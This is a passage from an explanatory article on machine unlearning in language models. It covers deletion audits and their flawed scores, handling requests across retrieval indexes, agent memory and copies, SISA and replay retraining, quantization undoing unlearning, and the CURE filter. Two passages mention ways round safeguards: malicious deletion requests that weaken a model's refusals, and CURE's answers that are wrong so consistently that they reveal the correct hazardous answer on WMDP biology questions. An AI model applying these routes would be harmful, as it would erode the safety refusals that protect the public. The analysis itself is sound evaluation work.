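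The system has more merit as a way to suppress answers, but the forgetting score is a poor measure of how well it does this. The score counts how many new content words from the correct answer reappear in the chatbot's reply. One TOFU question asks whether an author's works have academic or educational uses. The correct answer is that several health science courses use her books as key resources. The full system replied that institutions around the world use her works as textbook materials. This reply gives essentially the same answer, but it scores as forgotten because it repeats almost none of the counted words. A model with no information about the author might also have answered yes, so the example is better evidence of a fault in the score than of a leak.

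The leakage score is also flawed because it is perfect whenever the attack's AUC is 0.5 or lower, yet an attacker who notices an AUC well below 0.5 can reverse their guesses. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge this and separately report the distance from 0.5. With GapVeil, this distance was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all 11 methods, which gives the attacker an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65 despite the near-perfect leakage scores in the table. Without the added stages, the distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the system reduced leakage considerably for the leakiest methods but not at all for the least leaky ones.

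### Convincing one person without informing others

Evidence that a company deleted a record is also evidence that the record existed. Tiwary and colleagues describe this as the central tension in their work, because a gap large enough to prove deletion also reveals that the record was in the training data if outsiders can measure the gap. With GapWiden alone, the distance of the attacker's score from 0.5 rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

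Their solution lets only the provider compute the gap, while everyone else sees only the chatbot's text. The woman therefore has only the text and a score she has to trust. An independent auditor with access to both models could repeat the calculation for her. The company could also commit to both models and prove the score in zero knowledge, which should take far less computation than proving a training run because the models only have to process a few answers.

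Cryptographic evidence can leak information too. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' framework, the company moves a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each deleted record to a public list. According to Wang and colleagues, this reveals which entries people deleted and how many. If the records have a predictable format, someone who knows the woman's name and address could also compute the hash of her likely record and look for it on the list. In zkUnlearner, the company instead publishes a commitment to the bits of every data owner, including those who have requested nothing, so outsiders can't tell who deleted what. ZK-APEX publishes its list of zeroed weights, which depends on the forget set, so someone might try to reconstruct data from it. Maheri and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a possible defence.

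If a woman has to show a third party, such as a court, proof that a company deleted her customer record, she also reveals that she was a customer. If she wants to hide that, it might be better to have a regulator check a large batch of deletion requests and publish a result that names nobody.

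## Handling deletion requests in a running service

A proof or an audit score usually covers one set of weights, but the woman's customer record may have reached many other places by the time she writes to the company. Suppose the company trained its base model on the record, fine-tuned a customer-service version, compressed that version for phones, and built an assistant that searches the shop's documents and remembers conversations. After the company changes the base model, any of the other systems could still reveal her address.

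In their survey of research up to August 2026, Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model does not show that information has been removed from the systems around it, or that it will stay removed after later updates. They divide handling a request into seven stages. The company determines what the woman wants removed (request), which systems that covers (scope) and where in those systems the information is (localize). It then changes those places (execute), applies the changes to copies and derived files (propagate), tests the result (verify), and tests again after later changes (maintain).

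### The path of one record

| Place | What the company has to change | Available test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | The record, near-duplicates and backups | Search for exact and similar text | The company, or an auditor with access to the files |
| Base model | The weights | Extraction and membership tests, compared with a retrained reference | The company or an auditor; users can only try prompts |
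| Fine-tuned descendants | Every version built on the old weights | The same tests on each version | Whoever holds that version |
| Compressed copies | Every copy made from the old weights | The same tests at the lower precision | Whoever holds the copy |
| Retrieval index | The document, passages cut from it, index entries and cached answers | Searches for the address in several wordings, with the cache in use | The company or an auditor; users in part |
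| Agent memory | Stored entries, and summaries or plans based on them | Attempts to extract the address after deletion | The company; account holders for their own memory |
| Logs | Conversations and tool records that contain the address | Text search | The company or an auditor |
| Next training run | Any route by which the record could return | Search of the new corpus, then tests of the new model | The company or an auditor |

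To let a model look things up, software cuts documents into short passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. The service may also keep a cache of recent answers. Xu and colleagues give an example similar to the woman's case. An old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached answer. If the company deletes only the record, the cache can still reveal the address. They call this split forgetting. Restoring the index from a backup can also bring the address back, so the company has to deal with any snapshot it might use.

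Agent memory has the same weakness, because an assistant may store a conversation and later write a summary of it. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which Lei and colleagues planted invented strings in 50 conversation histories and tried to extract them after deletion. When they deleted only the original entries, the leakage score in the worst-affected part of the memory was still 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries lowered the scores to 0.11 and 0.10. Only a full purge or replacing the deleted content with a marker reduced the scores to zero. The audit did not test whether later conversations could bring the strings back.

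Deleting data from a model's memory does not remove it from the weights. Another study in the survey tried to remove 100 medical question-and-answer items from both a model with eight billion weights and its 2,000-entry memory. Searches of the memory no longer returned the items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Some of those correct answers probably came from general medical knowledge, which a model retrained without the items would also have.

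Other effects lie outside the company's control. An agent may have put the woman's address in an email, and deleting the agent's memory does not recall the email. Another business may have downloaded the fine-tuned model. The company can ask that business to replace its copy, but an acknowledgement is not evidence that it did so. Xu and colleagues would call the company's claim "boundary-limited" in that case. They would not let the company later narrow the boundary to exclude a place it had failed to test.

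### Counting what the company tested

The survey sorts evidence into six kinds. For the woman's request, efficacy means that the service no longer reveals her address, specificity means that unrelated information has not changed, and utility means that the service still does its job. Robustness means that hostile questions and other attempts at recovery do not bring the address back, and persistence means that later updates do not bring it back either. Completeness is how many of the places in the table anyone has checked.

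Xu and colleagues propose two figures for completeness. With every path weighted equally, they are

test coverage = paths tested / paths listed

and

pass coverage = paths passed / paths listed.

If the company lists the eight places above, tests six and finds the address in one of them, its test coverage is 75% and its pass coverage is 62.5%. Neither figure is the probability that deletion succeeded. The company could raise both by splitting a place that passes easily into two entries, and neither figure accounts for places missing from the list.

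Tests of efficacy and utility were common in the nine studies that Xu and colleagues compared in detail, but persistence and completeness received much less attention. WMDP and OpenUnlearning, for instance, gave only partial evidence of persistence, from tests after further training or compression. None of the studies that examined only models listed the places where the information might survive. The comparison rests on the reviewers' judgment, and they do not claim to have found every relevant study.

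### Training in separate shards

The base model takes the most computation to change. SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated") reduces the computation needed for exact deletion if the company plans for it before training. Bourtoule and colleagues described it in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which was published at a security conference in 2021. The scheme trains separate sub-models on separate parts of the data, called shards, and the sub-models exchange no information during training. Each sub-model receives its shard in slices, and the company saves the weights before adding each new slice. To answer a question, the service runs all the sub-models and combines their answers.

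To delete the woman's record, the company takes the one model trained on it, loads the weights saved just before the slice containing the record, and retrains from there without it. The other models were not trained on the record, so this is exact unlearning relative to SISA's training procedure. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most 5% of the computation of full training.

This advantage disappears when many requests arrive together. If m records lie at random in S shards, the expected share of shards that the company has to retrain is

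1 − (1 − 1/S)^m.

If SISA splits the training data at random into 20 shards and 99 records must be deleted, an expected 99.4% of the shards need retraining. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the computation needed for simultaneous requests among SISA's limitations.

SISA can also reduce accuracy. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that it preserves accuracy on simple tasks but needs help on complex ones, for instance from transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. If that starting model had been trained on the woman's record, SISA could not remove the record from it. A language model split this way would probably be much less accurate, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. The service would also have to run all 20 to answer one question.

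### Replaying the recorded training

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that keeps the usual single model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it. Databases recover from a crash in a similar way, by replaying a log of changes.

The log has a 32-byte entry for each microbatch, a small group of examples that the hardware processes together. Each entry holds a fingerprint of the examples and their order, the microbatch's length, the random seed, the learning rate, the update number, a mark if the microbatch is the last in its update, and a checksum. A separate, protected file links the fingerprints to the examples. The company also saves full checkpoints with the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that help determine the size of each update). To delete a record, the company loads a checkpoint from before the record first appeared and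 repeats the rest of training without it.

The result matches the retrained reference bit for bit only under strict conditions:

- The hardware, software versions and number format have to be the same, and every operation has to give the same result each time.
- The order of examples, the learning rates and the random numbers for the remaining examples must not change.
- The training loss has to be a sum over examples. With an average, dropping one example would change the influence of the others in its group.
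- If an update has no examples left, the software has to skip it without advancing the optimizer's counters.
- The checkpoint must contain no influence from the deleted record.

In an early test with a toy model, X started from a checkpoint already trained on some of the forget set. The weights then differed from the reference's by up to 0.029.

Later experiments met the conditions with larger models. X continued training two Pythia models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. The deletions included a random 5% of the data for the larger Pythia model and TOFU's 10% forget set for Llama. In each case, the replayed model's weights and optimizer state were identical to those of a separately trained reference model. The reference keeps the training data in its original order, with gaps where the deleted examples were, so it is one of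 the many models that training on the retain set could produce.

Each of these experiments ran on a single GPU. Developers train large models on many GPUs, which makes it harder to fix the order of every addition, and X has not demonstrated exact replay there. A company also cannot create the log after training, so most existing models do not qualify. The experiments could remove data only from the training that X recorded, not from Pythia's original pretraining. A log also does not prove that the operator was honest, since the operator could replace both the log and its checksums. An outsider would still need a trusted auditor or a proof of execution.

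The toy experiment gives another example of an audit that the reference model would fail. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.423 on the replayed model and 0.411 on the reference, which was retrained from scratch without the deleted records. Both values were outside the accepted range around 0.5.

### The cost of one request and of a monthly batch

For a model with 1.3 billion weights, X estimates 25.6 MB for a log of 800,000 microbatches and 13 GB for each full checkpoint. If each update uses 16 microbatches and the company saves a checkpoint every 250 updates, settings that X used in separate experiments, training takes 50,000 updates and produces 200 checkpoints. Together, the checkpoints take up 2.6 TB, about 100,000 times as much space as the log.

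The computation depends on where the earliest deleted record lies, because the company has to repeat all the training after that point. If m deleted records lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the earliest comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the company has to repeat an average of m/(m + 1) of the training run. The table compares this with SISA using 20 shards, without counting the further savings from slices.

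| Requests | Updates to replay | Share of full training, replay | Share of full training, SISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25,000 | 50% | 5% |
| Five in one batch | 41,667 | 83% | 23% |
| 99 in one monthly batch | 49,500 | 99% | 99.4% |
| 99, one at a time | 2,475,000 | 4,950% | 495% |

Collecting requests for a month reduces the computation for replay from about 50 training runs to one. But that run takes only 1% less computation than retraining from the beginning, so the log and checkpoints are of very little use for a large batch. X acknowledges that scattered requests can force nearly complete replay. An early version of the paper gave the longest replay as the time between two checkpoints. This is far too short, because every update after the woman's record depends on the weights that record changed, so the company has to continue the replay to the end of training.

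Training that passes over the data several times increases the amount of training that must be repeated, because every record appears in the first pass. With three passes, a single request requires repeating 83% of the training run on average. Near-duplicates can also increase this amount, since any one of them may come earlier than the record itself.

A company can reduce the retraining needed by choosing the order of its data. If it trains on customer records only in the last tenth of the run, deleting any number of them requires replaying at most that tenth. It could also train an adapter, a small set of added weights, on those records while keeping the base model's weights fixed. Deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from the records, unless someone has merged it into the base model. If each shop had its own adapter, the company would have to retrain only one after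 the woman's request.

After any replay, the company must also discard the old checkpoints saved after the record appeared in training, because they still contain the record's influence. X tested one request at a time and did not test this cleanup over a series of requests. The paper does not claim that replay alone satisfies the GDPR.

### When compression brings the answers back

A company that relies on approximate unlearning instead may undo it during ordinary maintenance. Quantization makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower precision. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can also restore knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) observed the same effect on MUSE's news articles. On average, the unlearned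 models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forget set at full precision, and about 54% after quantization to four bits.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains this by the way quantization rounds weights. With N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N.

Suppose the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5 and unlearning changes one of them from 0.13 to 0.12. With four bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.0625, so both values round to 0.125 and the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is about 0.004, and they round to different values. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of 0.01 has an 84% chance of disappearing at four bits. Unlearning methods often make small changes to many weights, partly to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can undo much of the unlearning.

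Quantization may also alter the answers of a model retrained without the articles, so a rise from 13% to 54% does not mean that 41% of the articles' content came back. Xu and colleagues therefore ask testers to apply the same change to this reference model.

The 2024 study proposes using a large learning rate on the weights that matter most to the forget set, so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding. The later work on MUSE treats rounding as a limited disturbance of the weights and seeks an unlearned model that can withstand it. With either method, the company still has to test the compressed file its customers will use. Exact retraining avoids the problem because the deleted record never shaped the new weights, so rounding cannot restore its influence.

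### Twenty requests in a row

A service receives requests continually, and each approximate update starts from a model that earlier updates may already have damaged. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested unlearning methods over 20 successive requests. With NPO, the model leaked little but became practically unusable after the first few requests. With RMU, the model's usefulness fell gradually to about 75% of its original level, but the final model still leaked nearly 40% as much as the original in tests that included indirect questions.

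An average over all requests could hide the return of information deleted in an early request. MUSE measured how useful a model remained after successive requests, but Xu and colleagues note that it did not check whether the earlier deletions had held. A company would have to repeat the tests for all past requests after each update. With 99 requests and one update a month, that would mean 7,722 checks in the first year. The company would also need to keep test questions and answers for each person, and these might contain the details that the person wanted deleted.

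Some deletion requests may be attacks. The survey cites work in which malicious requests made a model forget too much or weakened its refusals. The company therefore has to establish who is asking and what they are entitled to have removed. After the update, it has to test the model's safety as well as what the model remembers.

### Correcting answers without changing the weights

The third method, Kim and colleagues' own CURE, stayed stable over all 20 requests because it does not change the base model. The base model drafts an answer, and a search then goes through a list of forbidden facts to find the entries most similar to the question and draft. A small adapter checks whether the draft reveals any of them and, if it does, writes a new answer. For a new request, the company only has to add an entry to the list.

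On TOFU, the researchers also asked indirect questions that described an author, for instance as "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", instead of giving the name. CURE reduced leakage on these questions by 69.2% compared with the original model, while RMU reduced it by 6.7% and ECO, the prompt-corrupting filter that Thaker and colleagues tested, by 11.2%. CURE also avoided the loss of answer quality that the other methods caused. Still, about 31% of the original leakage remained, and the adapter had trained on data about some of TOFU's retained authors, so the test questions were similar in style to its training data.

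CURE's replies to questions about hazardous knowledge pose a different problem, because they are wrong so consistently that they can help a user find the correct answer. On WMDP's biology questions, the share of correct answers fell from 62.45% to 0.08%, while 97.41% of replies were still one of the four options. Guessing would get 25% right, so a user can rule out whichever option CURE gives. Someone who could get three different options from it for one question would know that the fourth was probably correct. Kim and colleagues count low accuracy as success, even when it is below the level of guessing.

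CURE took 1.32 times as long as the base model to answer TOFU questions. The extra time should be smaller in a service where few questions touch on the list, because the adapter writes a new answer only when it detects a leak. CURE shares the usual limits of output filters, so it may make most sense as a temporary way to protect her in the weeks or months before the company can retrain.

### What companies promise and what they publish

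*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes AI music developers who assure musicians that they can remove a work from a model after training, one of the more explicit commercial promises about unlearning. Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who campaigns for artists' rights, calls this practically fiction and has started an online collection of research on the subject. Houghton names no company that makes the promise and cites no test of a commercial music model, so the article documents a dispute over such claims but provides no evidence of how any particular product performs.

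Castle's most useful point is that a contractual promise to leave a song out of future training is different from proof that an existing model has forgotten it. A company could keep that promise by deleting a file from its corpus, without changing the current model or any copy of it. An auditor could check the promise by searching the next training corpus. Checking a claim about the current model would require testing its weights against a suitable reference, and checking a claim about the service would also require testing the other places in the table.

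*Unlearning at Scale*, by the founder of the company Zephara AI, provides evidence that is easier to check. The founder released the code, the exact versions of the models and data, and fingerprints of the final weights, so that others can repeat the runs on matching hardware. The paper's claim is limited to exact replay of recorded training on one GPU. It does not rank the method against approximate ones or guarantee that every fact in a deleted record has become inaccessible. A musician or customer who wants a broader assurance from a company could ask which model versions and copies its promise covers, who tested them, and whether anyone will test them again after the next update.
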